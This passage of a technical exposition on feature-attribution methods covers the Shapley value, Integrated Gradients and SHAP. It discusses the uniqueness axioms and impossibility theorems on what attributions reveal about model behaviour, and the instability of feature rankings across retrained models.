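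FullGrad nevertheless did well in Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out its lowest-ranked pixels changed the classifier's output less than blacking out those chosen by competing methods. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, removing its highest-ranked pixels and retraining the classifier reduced accuracy the most. FullGrad did less well at choosing which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. That task depends on the sign of each pixel's contribution, so a version without absolute values worked better.

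### When the axioms leave exactly one method

Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm that buys goods abroad. Its expenditure is the amount bought times the price in foreign currency times the exchange rate. Expenditure rises from 4 to 90 between two quarters. The table compares two ways of dividing the increase of 86.

| Variable | Before | After | Change times derivative at the end | Shapley value |
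|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 | 5 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Price | 1 | 12 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Total | | | 130.5 | 86 |

Expenditure is a multilinear function, meaning a sum of products in which no variable is raised to a power above 1. Sun and Sundararajan consider sums of a multilinear function and any number of one-variable functions. For this class, they state that exactly one complete method satisfies additivity, their local dummy rule, feature symmetry and two further axioms:

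- **Conditional nonnegativity:** If the output never falls as a feature rises, a feature that rose from its baseline cannot get a negative attribution, and one that fell cannot get a positive one.
- **Affine scale invariance:** A joint change of units has no effect on the attributions, as in the earlier example of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The one-variable functions are easy. Additivity, completeness and the dummy axiom give each feature the change in its own function.

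For multilinear functions, Sun and Sundararajan prove that additivity, the local dummy rule and conditional nonnegativity allow only weighted averages over the orders in which features can switch from baseline to input. The weights may still depend on the input and the baseline. For example, a rule could always switch the feature with the larger change first and weight tied orders equally. For $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,3)$, $x_2$ switches first and adds nothing, so $x_1$ gets the whole 3. This rule respects feature symmetry, but measuring $x_1$ in much smaller units would reverse the order.

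Affine scale invariance is the decisive axiom. It allows every feature to be rescaled to a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, which makes the weights the same in every case. All features then have equal values, so feature symmetry applies to them and makes all orders equally likely. The result is the Shapley value with a single baseline, which gives 3/2 to each feature in this example. On this class of functions it equals Integrated Gradients, so Sun and Sundararajan call it the Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method.

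The axiom must also cover reversals of scale. Sun and Sundararajan state it only for positive scale factors, which is not enough when some features rise and others fall. For example, a rule that switches all rising features first, in random order, and then all falling ones satisfies their axioms as written. But when the input to $x_1x_2$ changes from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, this rule attributes 1 to $x_1$ and $-1$ to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Lundstrom's version allows any nonzero factor, so it covers the joint recoding of $x$ as $1-x$ and excludes this rule.

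Among attribution methods that use a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight line, satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that symmetry alone was enough, but Lerma and Lucas, and later Lundstrom, found curved paths that also preserve symmetry because they become straight whenever the symmetry condition applies. For $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,\tfrac12)$, Lundstrom's path gives 0.4 and 0.1, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 to each feature. Rescaling $x_2$ so that it also ends at 1 straightens the curved path and changes its attributions to 0.25 each, which violates affine scale invariance. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that averages over several paths can also preserve symmetry, and the Shapley value is such an average.

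Sun and Sundararajan also prove that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for all inputs and baselines only on their class of functions. For functions outside this class, at least two methods satisfy all the axioms, and their attributions can differ greatly. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley value splits the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of $100/101$. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, the Shapley value splits the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives all of it to $x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results for $\min$ "somewhat subjective".

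Lundstrom uses an axiom called proportionality to distinguish Integrated Gradients from other attribution methods. If a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the axiom requires each attribution to be proportional to the input's value. Lundstrom admits that this seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Investors' contributions are all measured in money, but a model's features rarely share a unit.

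## Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing about model behaviour

With a single baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, linearity, feature symmetry and the dummy axiom. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a January 2024 PNAS paper that someone using a complete and linear method may do no better than a coin toss at predicting how the model's output changes near the input.

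### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant, and her income gets a positive attribution. She wants to know whether earning a little more would raise her score. In general terms, she is asking how the model's output changes as one feature $j$, here income, moves between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j+\delta$, where $x_j$ is its present value.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider two versions of this question. In the recourse task, the user asks whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. In the spurious-features task, a developer asks whether the output depends on the feature at all, for example whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

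Both tasks are hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves one way in the window, such as having a constant output, and the alternative is that it behaves another way, such as having an output that varies by a significant amount. Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the sets of models that behave in these two ways. The user sees the attributions $\phi(f)$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi(f))$. She may choose any rule $h$, including one that uses her knowledge of the input, the baseline and the attribution method.

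Specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one. Since the user doesn't know which model she faces, Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models in question:

$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in F_0}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in F_1}h(\phi(f)).$$

A perfect test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. In the theorem, random guessing means ignoring the attributions and rejecting with a fixed probability $p$. This gives a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which sum to 1.

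### Rising, falling and flat models with the same attribution

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the input be $x=0.1$, let the baseline be uniform on the interval from $-1$ to 1, and let the window have radius 0.2, so that it runs from $-0.1$ to 0.3. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution:

$$\phi=f(0.1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=f(0.1)-\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}f(t)\,dt.$$

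SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete method therefore agree here.

The model $f(x)=x$ rises everywhere and has an average output of 0, so its attribution at $x=0.1$ is 0.1. The model $0.2-x$ has the same output at that input but falls everywhere. Its average output is 0.2, so its attribution is $-0.1$. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, she could tell from the sign whether it rises or falls.

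The falling model can be changed outside the window by subtracting a triangular bump $T$, which is 0 up to $-0.9$, rises to 1 at $-0.5$, returns to 0 at $-0.1$ and stays there. The triangle has area 0.4, so $T$ averages 0.2 over the interval. Subtracting it lowers the model's average from 0.2 to 0 without affecting the window, so the attribution becomes 0.1, the same as for the rising model. Other multiples of $T$ produce the remaining rows of the table.

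| Model | Output in the window | Average output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Rises from −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $0.2-x-T(x)$ | Falls from 0.3 to −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $0.1-\tfrac12T(x)$ | Constant at 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $x+\tfrac12T(x)$ | Rises from −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

All four models output 0.1 at the input, so also knowing the prediction would not help the user. The models in the top and bottom rows are identical throughout the window but have different attributions.

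None of these models is complicated. Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce the bump, since

$$T(x)=2.5\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.9)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.1)\bigr].$$

### The theorem and its proof

Besides completeness and separable linearity, the theorem assumes that the baseline for feature $j$ falls outside the window with positive probability. A single baseline point must therefore lie outside the window. If the whole baseline lay inside, completeness would tie the attribution to the model's behaviour there. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks is.

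Under these assumptions, the paper's Theorem 3.3 states that every complete and linear method and every test $h$ satisfy

$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}.$$

No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee more than random guessing does.

The proof depends on Theorem 3.4, which says that a model can combine any behaviour in the window with any attribution. Let $g$ be a piecewise linear function of feature $j$ with the desired behaviour, and let $T$ be a bump that is zero in the window and positive somewhere outside it. By the assumption about the baseline, one can choose $T$ so that its average $\mathbb{E}[T(X_j)]$ is positive. Now consider the model

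$$f(x)=g(x_j)-c\,T(x_j).$$

It depends only on feature $j$. By separable linearity, $j$ gets the attribution it would get if it were the only feature, and completeness determines that attribution. Since $T(x_j)=0$,

$$\phi_j(f)=g(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g(X_j)]+c\,\mathbb{E}[T(X_j)].$$

The last term can take any value, so a suitable $c$ produces any attribution. The other features' attributions don't help the user either, because if the model also includes a separate one-feature function for each of those features, the same formula sets their attributions without changing the effect of moving feature $j$.

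We can choose one model from $F_0$ and one from $F_1$ with identical attributions. The user sees the same numbers in both cases, so she rejects with the same probability $p$. Her specificity is then at most $1-p$ and her sensitivity at most $p$, so they sum to at most 1.

A method can be both complete and linear. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and the theorem's proof assumes such a method. Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem, by contrast, shows that two properties of a saliency map are incompatible. The theorem here also doesn't show that the attributions are wrong. In the top three rows of the table, 0.1 is exactly the difference between the output and its average, but it is a mistake to infer from this difference what the model does nearby. Giving up completeness isn't enough to solve the problem, because a method that assigns zero to everything is no more useful to the applicant.

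SHAP with the conditional game violates separable linearity when features are correlated, as an earlier section showed, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The construction still works against a user who looks only at the attribution for feature $j$. If the model depends only on that feature, the feature's marginal contribution to a coalition $S$ is $g(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g(X_j)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Subtracting a bump outside the window raises this contribution for the empty coalition and doesn't lower it for any other, so choosing the right multiple of the bump can give $j$ any attribution.

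### Recourse, spurious features and the gradient

A positive attribution for income therefore doesn't guarantee that more income would raise the applicant's score. The developer can't conclude from an attribution of zero that the classifier ignores the watermark near this image, or from a large attribution that it responds to the watermark there. The bottom two rows of the table are examples of these two errors.

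The sign of an attribution can mislead even when the model is linear. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$, its attribution is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, so a feature with positive weight gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. For example, if $f(x)=x$ and the average input is 0, the input $-0.1$ gets an attribution of $-0.1$. Dividing the attribution by $x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ recovers the weight of a linear model. The theorem also covers users who make this correction, because $h$ may depend on the input and the baseline.

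The gradient does better on the four models in the table. Its values at 0.1 are 1, $-1$, 0 and 1, which correctly describe how each model behaves in the window. More generally, if the derivative at the input is positive, a small enough increase in the feature must raise the output. Complete and linear methods give no such guarantee, however small the window, if some of the baseline lies outside it, because the bump can be placed there too.

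The gradient approximates the effect of a small enough change to the input, but how small depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. If a model is flat within 0.01 of the input but climbs steeply at a distance of 0.1, the gradient is zero even though the feature matters over a window that includes the climb. For decision trees, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient is reliable over a window of fixed size only if the user also knows how quickly the slope can change.

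### Random models and trained networks

An obvious objection is that the theorem is about the worst case, where an adversary chooses the model. A test that fails in that case can still be right about nearly every model that anyone would train. How often the sign of an attribution is misleading in practice depends on which models are likely.

A simple random model gives an idea of the possible error rates. Take one feature, a single baseline at 0 and an input to its right. Suppose the model has slope $A$ in the window and slope $B$ between the baseline and the window, a distance of $u$. The output changes by $Bu$ before the window and by $A\delta$ from the window's edge to the input, so

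$$\phi=Bu+A\delta.$$

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent draws from the same continuous distribution, with positive and negative values equally likely. The attribution has the wrong sign if $A$ and $B$ have opposite signs and $u|B|>\delta|A|$. The signs differ with probability 1/2. If $u=\delta$, the inequality holds half the time, so the attribution has the wrong sign with probability 1/4. As the baseline moves further away, the inequality almost always holds and this probability approaches 1/2.

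This conclusion is weaker than the worst-case theorem. A sign that is right three quarters of the time is useful evidence. In this example the attribution becomes uninformative only when the distance to the baseline is large compared with the window, though that may well be the usual case when someone is considering a small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, including a wine-quality dataset and the CIFAR-10 image collection. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions for various features. They then compared the attributions with the networks' behaviour on the recourse and spurious-features tasks. Each attribution cutoff gives a sensitivity and a specificity, and plotting these pairs for all cutoffs produces a ROC curve. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to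 the diagonal line that random guessing gives.

Some tests were right more than half the time, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that guessing can achieve this when one answer is more common than the other. ROC curves avoid the problem by treating the two kinds of error separately.

The experiments, unlike the theorem, support the claim that these attributions are of little use for the two tasks on ordinary networks. The near-chance results for recourse may come from using a cutoff on the raw attribution. Such a cutoff would do badly even for linear models if inputs fall on both sides of the average, because the attribution changes sign there. The spurious-features results are stronger evidence because they depend on the size of an effect, not its direction. Retraining can also change which features rank highest, a separate problem that *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses.

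In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with the effects of interventions inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into thousands of components, trained classifiers to predict from these components whether a film review was positive, and computed attributions for 116 components. They then changed each of the 116 inside the language model and measured how this shifted the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful".

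The attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of these shifts. Their correlations with the direction of the shifts were between $-0.16$ and $-0.05$, and none was statistically significant. The plain weights of the linear classifier had a much higher correlation with direction, 0.41.

Averaging probably explains part of this difference. The scores were averages over 2,000 sentences, and an earlier section showed that signed SHAP values average to about zero over the data for any model, so the scores could contain little information about direction. For single sentences, and only among components active in them, SHAP's correlation with direction was small, at 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for a small neural network. The comparison is also imperfect because the attributions explain the classifiers, while the interventions measure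 the language model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects. With the neural network classifier, correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about a model's behaviour. In the one-feature example, all complete methods agree perfectly, yet they give the rising and falling models the same attribution.

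In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel argue that local Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer the applicant's question without attributions, by entering a slightly higher income and comparing the scores. They can also check whether a feature matters anywhere in the window by trying many random values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a test can approach perfect sensitivity and specificity if the model's output cannot change too quickly.

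Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user cares about differences of at least $\varepsilon$ from the current output. She evaluates the model at $n$ random points in the window, with the other features fixed, and reports an effect if any output differs from the current one. She never reports an effect for a model that is constant in the window, so her specificity is 1.

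If the output does differ by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must still differ at every point less than $\varepsilon/L$ away. At least the stretch on the side towards the input lies inside the window, which has length $2\delta$. Each random point therefore has a chance of at least $\varepsilon/(2L\delta)$ of revealing the difference, and

$$\text{Sens}\ge 1-\Bigl(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

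With $\delta=0.2$, $L=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each evaluation succeeds with probability at least 0.05. A hundred evaluations then find the effect with probability above 0.99.

Checking ten features at a hundred evaluations each takes 1,000 evaluations. By comparison, computing exact SHAP values for ten features takes 20,480 evaluations if the value of each of the 1,024 coalitions is averaged over 20 background records. For images with thousands of pixels, the developer would have to test groups of pixels instead, such as the region containing the watermark.

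Querying a model directly gives a guarantee only with a bound on how fast the output can change, and for a deep network that bound may be unknown or too large to be useful. Changing one feature alone can also create an impossible input, such as a car listed as having no airbag but also as having a working one. And an applicant usually can't query the bank's model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers outsiders who can query both a model's decisions and the provider's explanations, and proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries they need to check that the explanations are consistent.

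### What knowledge of the model changes

The theorem requires a rich class of models, so its conclusion may not hold when more is known about the model. For example, if a lender forces its model to be monotone in income and uses a single baseline with a lower income than the applicant's, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value cannot give income the wrong sign, because raising income can only move the output in one direction.

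Knowing that a model is monotonic is not enough when the baseline is a distribution. With the uniform baseline from the earlier example, the function $x+10\max(x-0.3,0)$ rises everywhere, but its steep part above 0.3 raises the average output to 1.225. The attribution at $x=0.1$ is therefore negative, at $0.1-1.225=-1.125$. Whether knowledge of the model helps can thus depend on the choice of baseline.

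Knowing that the model is nearly linear also helps. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that for smooth models, any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom equals the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. With one feature and a single baseline $x'$, this is the Taylor expansion

$$\phi=f'(x)(x-x')+r,\qquad |r|\le\tfrac12 M(x-x')^2,$$

where $M$ is the largest size of the second derivative. After dividing by $x-x'$, the user gets the right sign for the slope whenever $|f'(x)|>\tfrac12M|x-x'|$. If the baseline is one unit away and $M=0.5$, this covers every slope steeper than 0.25. The general bound is proportional to the number of features as well as to $M$. It also requires that the attributions not change much when the model changes only slightly, so it says little about a strongly curved model with many inputs.

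In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when an explanation gives the user new information. They start with all models in a known class that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

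By this standard, SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the average output and the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. A deep tree can match any labels on a given sample by using tiny regions that avoid all those points and barely affect the average. The trees consistent with the SHAP values can therefore fit a sample as well as the full set of trees can. SHAP is also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though each feature's SHAP value then equals that feature's own term minus its average.

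SHAP does become informative for trees of limited depth if the sample is large enough. But this guarantee is limited, because the proof uses only the sum of the attributions. From that sum and the prediction, the user can work out the model's average output. A tree that has used all its leaves to fit a sample may be unable to match that average as well, in which case the user can rule it out. The guarantee doesn't imply that the applicant can learn from the attribution for income whether to earn more. Any reduction in complexity also counts as informative, however small.

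Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about gradients, which are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if there are limits on both the slope and how fast it changes. A provider could also state how much the gradient can vary within a given distance of the input. The explanation would then be informative even if only the size of the slope has a known limit. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations without such information would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

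### Different tasks, different answers

One could also object that Bilodeau and colleagues chose tasks for which SHAP and Integrated Gradients were not designed. Someone who wants to divide up the difference between an applicant's score and the average score needs attributions that add up to that difference, and completeness guarantees that they do. The objection is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help users who treat attributions as advice about what to change.

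A third task is to find which variables are related to the quantity the model predicts. Suppose a model estimates a parcel's weight by subtracting the weight of its container from the reading on a scale. Container weight may be unrelated to parcel weight, yet the model needs it to correct the reading. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient among the methods that give suppressors nonzero attributions. A nonzero attribution correctly shows that the model uses container weight, but it misleads a user who wants to know which variables are related to parcel weight.

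Attributions for many inputs can sometimes answer questions that attributions for one input cannot. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can drop a feature the output depends on. In the paper's example, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The output depends on feature 1, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. The paper's version of SHAP uses the marginal game, which also evaluates the model at points off the ring, and the outputs there were chosen to make feature 1's SHAP values zero on the ring.

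To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately, which produces combinations of values that the original records lack, and then compute SHAP values for the shuffled records. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every such combination if and only if the output does not depend on the feature at any of them. A small average SHAP value over the shuffled data also implies that removing the feature has little effect. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, no matter how poorly it approximates the exact SHAP values.

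This positive result is compatible with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it uses attributions at many inputs to answer a question about the whole model. In the earlier table, the model $x+\tfrac12T(x)$ has an attribution of 0 at the input 0.1. Its attribution at 0.2 is 0.1, so a second input is enough to show that the model uses the feature.

### Limits on recourse and on local approximation

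Providing recourse is difficult even when a method's designer knows the model completely. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call a method recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that is within the user's reach and achieves her goal, whenever such a change exists. A method is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input. They prove that, for a wide range of goals, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

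The function $f(x)=x^2$ shows why. Suppose the user can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right achieves this if $(x+1)^2-x^2\ge0.5$, which means $x\ge-0.25$. By symmetry, moving left achieves it if $x\le0.25$. To indicate a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below $-0.25$ and positive above $0.25$. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between those points, and there it indicates no direction even though moving either way would achieve the user's goal.

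SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random points near the input, gives $2x$ for this function. It is robust but provides no recourse at 0. Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with the desired result, always provide recourse but can jump when two such inputs are equally near. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting several directions at once. They also prove that robustness and recourse are both possible for a classifier if the inputs with the desired result form a convex set, since the nearest such input is then unique and varies continuously.

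Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient, all fit a linear function to the model around the input. The methods differ in how they measure error and in the neighbourhood over which they fit. The paper also proves that for any linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as large as that of the best linear approximation to the model over all inputs. The proof finds a point where the explanation fits badly and chooses a neighbourhood that contains that point.

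The three theorems restrict different things. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what a user can infer from complete and linear attributions when she doesn't know the model. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem applies to every attribution method, complete or not, and the conflict it identifies comes from requiring continuity. Han and colleagues prove only that no linear approximation is good everywhere unless the model itself is linear.

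Han and colleagues' account of neighbourhoods also helps to explain why SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail the recourse task. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients fits a line over the segment from the baseline to the input, and KernelSHAP fits one over inputs in which some features keep their values and the others are zero. Neither neighbourhood is the user's window. In the one-feature example, the window covers only a fifth of the baseline's range, and the bump that equalises the attributions lies elsewhere in that range. Han and colleagues recommend choosing the neighbourhood before the method. For a question about the window, this means fitting a line to outputs from inside the window, which again requires access to the model.

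## Correlated features prevent a ranking that is faithful, stable and total

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about what a user can infer from one model's attributions, but retraining causes a different problem. A bank that retrains its model on the same data may get almost the same decisions but different attributions. In May 2026, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads published a theorem showing that if the order of importance of two features differs among equally good models, no single ranking can match all the models and still put every feature in order.

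The bank records steady income twice, on the application form ($x_1$) and in a payroll database ($x_2$). One training run might produce a model that returns $x_1$, and another a model that returns $x_2$. The two models make the same decision for every real applicant. With the marginal game, the average absolute SHAP value is 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ under the first model, and the reverse under the second.

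### The three demands and the proof

Let $\phi_j(f)$ be a global attribution of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value. Write $j\succ k$ if a ranking puts $j$ above $k$, which rules out $k\succ j$. The theorem concerns three demands:

- A faithful ranking never puts $j$ above $k$ when the model gives $k$ the larger attribution.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
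- A total ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. The paper's word for this is "complete", but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$ there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)\quad\text{and}\quad \phi_k(f')>\phi_j(f').$$

The name "Rashomon" comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it in 2001 to the observation that many different models can fit the same data well. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose average error on the data is within a chosen limit. The property matters only for models in such a set, because disagreement between a good model and a bad one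 is unsurprising.

A total ranking has either $j\succ k$ or $k\succ j$, and a stable ranking keeps the same order for both models. The order $j\succ k$ contradicts $f'$, and $k\succ j$ contradicts $f$.

The paper defines faithfulness more strictly, requiring $j\succ k$ whenever $\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)$. Under that definition, a faithful ranking must order the two features one way for $f$ and the opposite way for $f'$, so it cannot be stable, even if totality is dropped. A tie would be unfaithful to both models. Reporting ties, the paper's proposed remedy, therefore works only under the weaker definition given here.

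The proof compares two numbers for each model, however they were computed. It uses neither additivity nor any other axiom from game theory, so replacing Shapley values with another score does not avoid the impossibility if good models still produce conflicting rankings under that score. Conditional Shapley values, for instance, give two identical features equal scores, but the rankings can conflict again when the features are imperfectly correlated.

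The three researchers also compared SHAP with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows after shuffling a feature's values. They used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which contain 30 measurements from images of cell samples. The flip rate of a pair of features is how often their order differs between retrained models, and a rate of 50% is as bad as tossing a coin. Across 50 models, the flip rate was above 10% for 41% of pairs with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance.

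### Why good models disagree

If swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, then swapping those inputs in a model exchanges their attributions without changing its accuracy. Every model that gives the two features different attributions therefore has an equally accurate counterpart in which their ranking is reversed. If the training procedure favours neither feature, the two rankings are equally likely.

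This argument does not mention correlation, which instead determines how lopsided a good model can be. Let the outcome be $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. A model that predicts $2x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ adds

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-x_2)^2\bigr]=2(1-\rho)$$

to the mean squared error. With $\rho=0.99$ this is 0.02, a tiny amount next to the variance of $x_1+x_2$, which is 3.98. With $\rho=0$ it is 2, and the model is no better than predicting the average for everyone. But even uncorrelated features allow weights of 1.1 and 0.9, in either order, for the same extra error of 0.02. The paper lists zero correlation as an escape from the theorem, which is too optimistic for features of equal importance.

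The stability of a ranking depends as much on how similar the features' importance is as on their correlation. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their importance differs clearly and their flip rate is only 2%. Data from the lender Lending Club contain three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs. The difference in importance needed for a stable ranking is less clear. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, one simulation in the paper has a flip rate of 48% and another has no flips.

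### How uneven the attributions become

The theorem requires only the Rashomon property, but the paper's estimates of how unequal the attributions become also require assumptions about how models use their features.

The main estimate is for boosted trees. Boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left. Once the model uses one feature of a correlated pair, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other feature's variance is new information. The researchers assume that the numbers of splits on the two features have this ratio, and that attributions are proportional to the number of splits. The feature that the model used first then gets

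$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times the attribution of the other. The table compares this prediction with the ratios of split counts that they measured.

| Correlation | Predicted | Trees with one split | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
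| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula greatly overstates the effect at high correlations. For trees with one split, the fit improves if $\rho^2$ is multiplied by about 0.6, because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. In the deeper trees, depth affects the ratio more than correlation does.

For the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes some weights to zero, the paper gives an infinite ratio at any positive correlation. This result assumes that the Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which often happens when features are nearly identical but is not true in general. In the example with outcome $x_1+x_2$, given unlimited data and a small penalty, the Lasso gives both features the same positive weight whenever $\rho<1$.

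A random forest trains its trees independently, so random variation among individual trees averages out and the predicted ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The attributions become nearly equal, but their order can still change, because a small difference can change sign as easily as a large one. The researchers did not test the predictions for the Lasso or random forests.

They checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The core theorem's only substantive premise is the Rashomon property, while the full set of results relies on 16 axioms, including the split counts for boosted trees. The Lean proofs establish that the results follow from these axioms, but only measurements like those in the table can show whether the axioms describe real models. The checking also uncovered a mistake in an early version, which assumed that each feature in a group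 dominates equally often in every collection of models. This is false for a collection that repeats a single model.

### How common the problem is

To find out how often rankings change in practice, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, and called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about its order. At least one unstable pair appeared in 52 datasets (68%). These were 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

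The survey shows that the problem is widespread in benchmark data, but a dataset needs only one unstable pair to count, which is a low bar. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, and the test counts pairs even when neither feature matters much to the model. The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models can miss unstable pairs, but it can also wrongly flag stable ones. If each model has a 5% chance of reversing a pair, at least three of 20 will do so about 7.5% of the time, and a large dataset may contain hundreds of such pairs.

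Neural networks have the same problem. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that networks differing only in their random starting weights often have markedly different attributions for the same input, even when they assign it the same class.

Attributions can also vary when the model stays fixed, because many programs estimate Shapley values from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) documents this variation even for a credit refusal that the model makes with high confidence. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads measured it for one neural network on the breast cancer data. When they repeated the SHAP calculation, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background records and 4% with 200. When they retrained the network, 87% were unstable, so better estimates of the Shapley values would remove only a small part of the instability.

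### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains many models independently, averages their attributions, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. If half of the bank's training runs return $x_1$ and half return $x_2$, each record gets an average attribution of 1/4, so the two share a rank.

Averaging helps when one feature really is more important across training runs. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between the two attributions and $\sigma$ its standard deviation from model to model. With $M$ models, the average has the wrong order with probability of about $\Phi(-\sqrt{M}\,\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Keeping this below 5% requires

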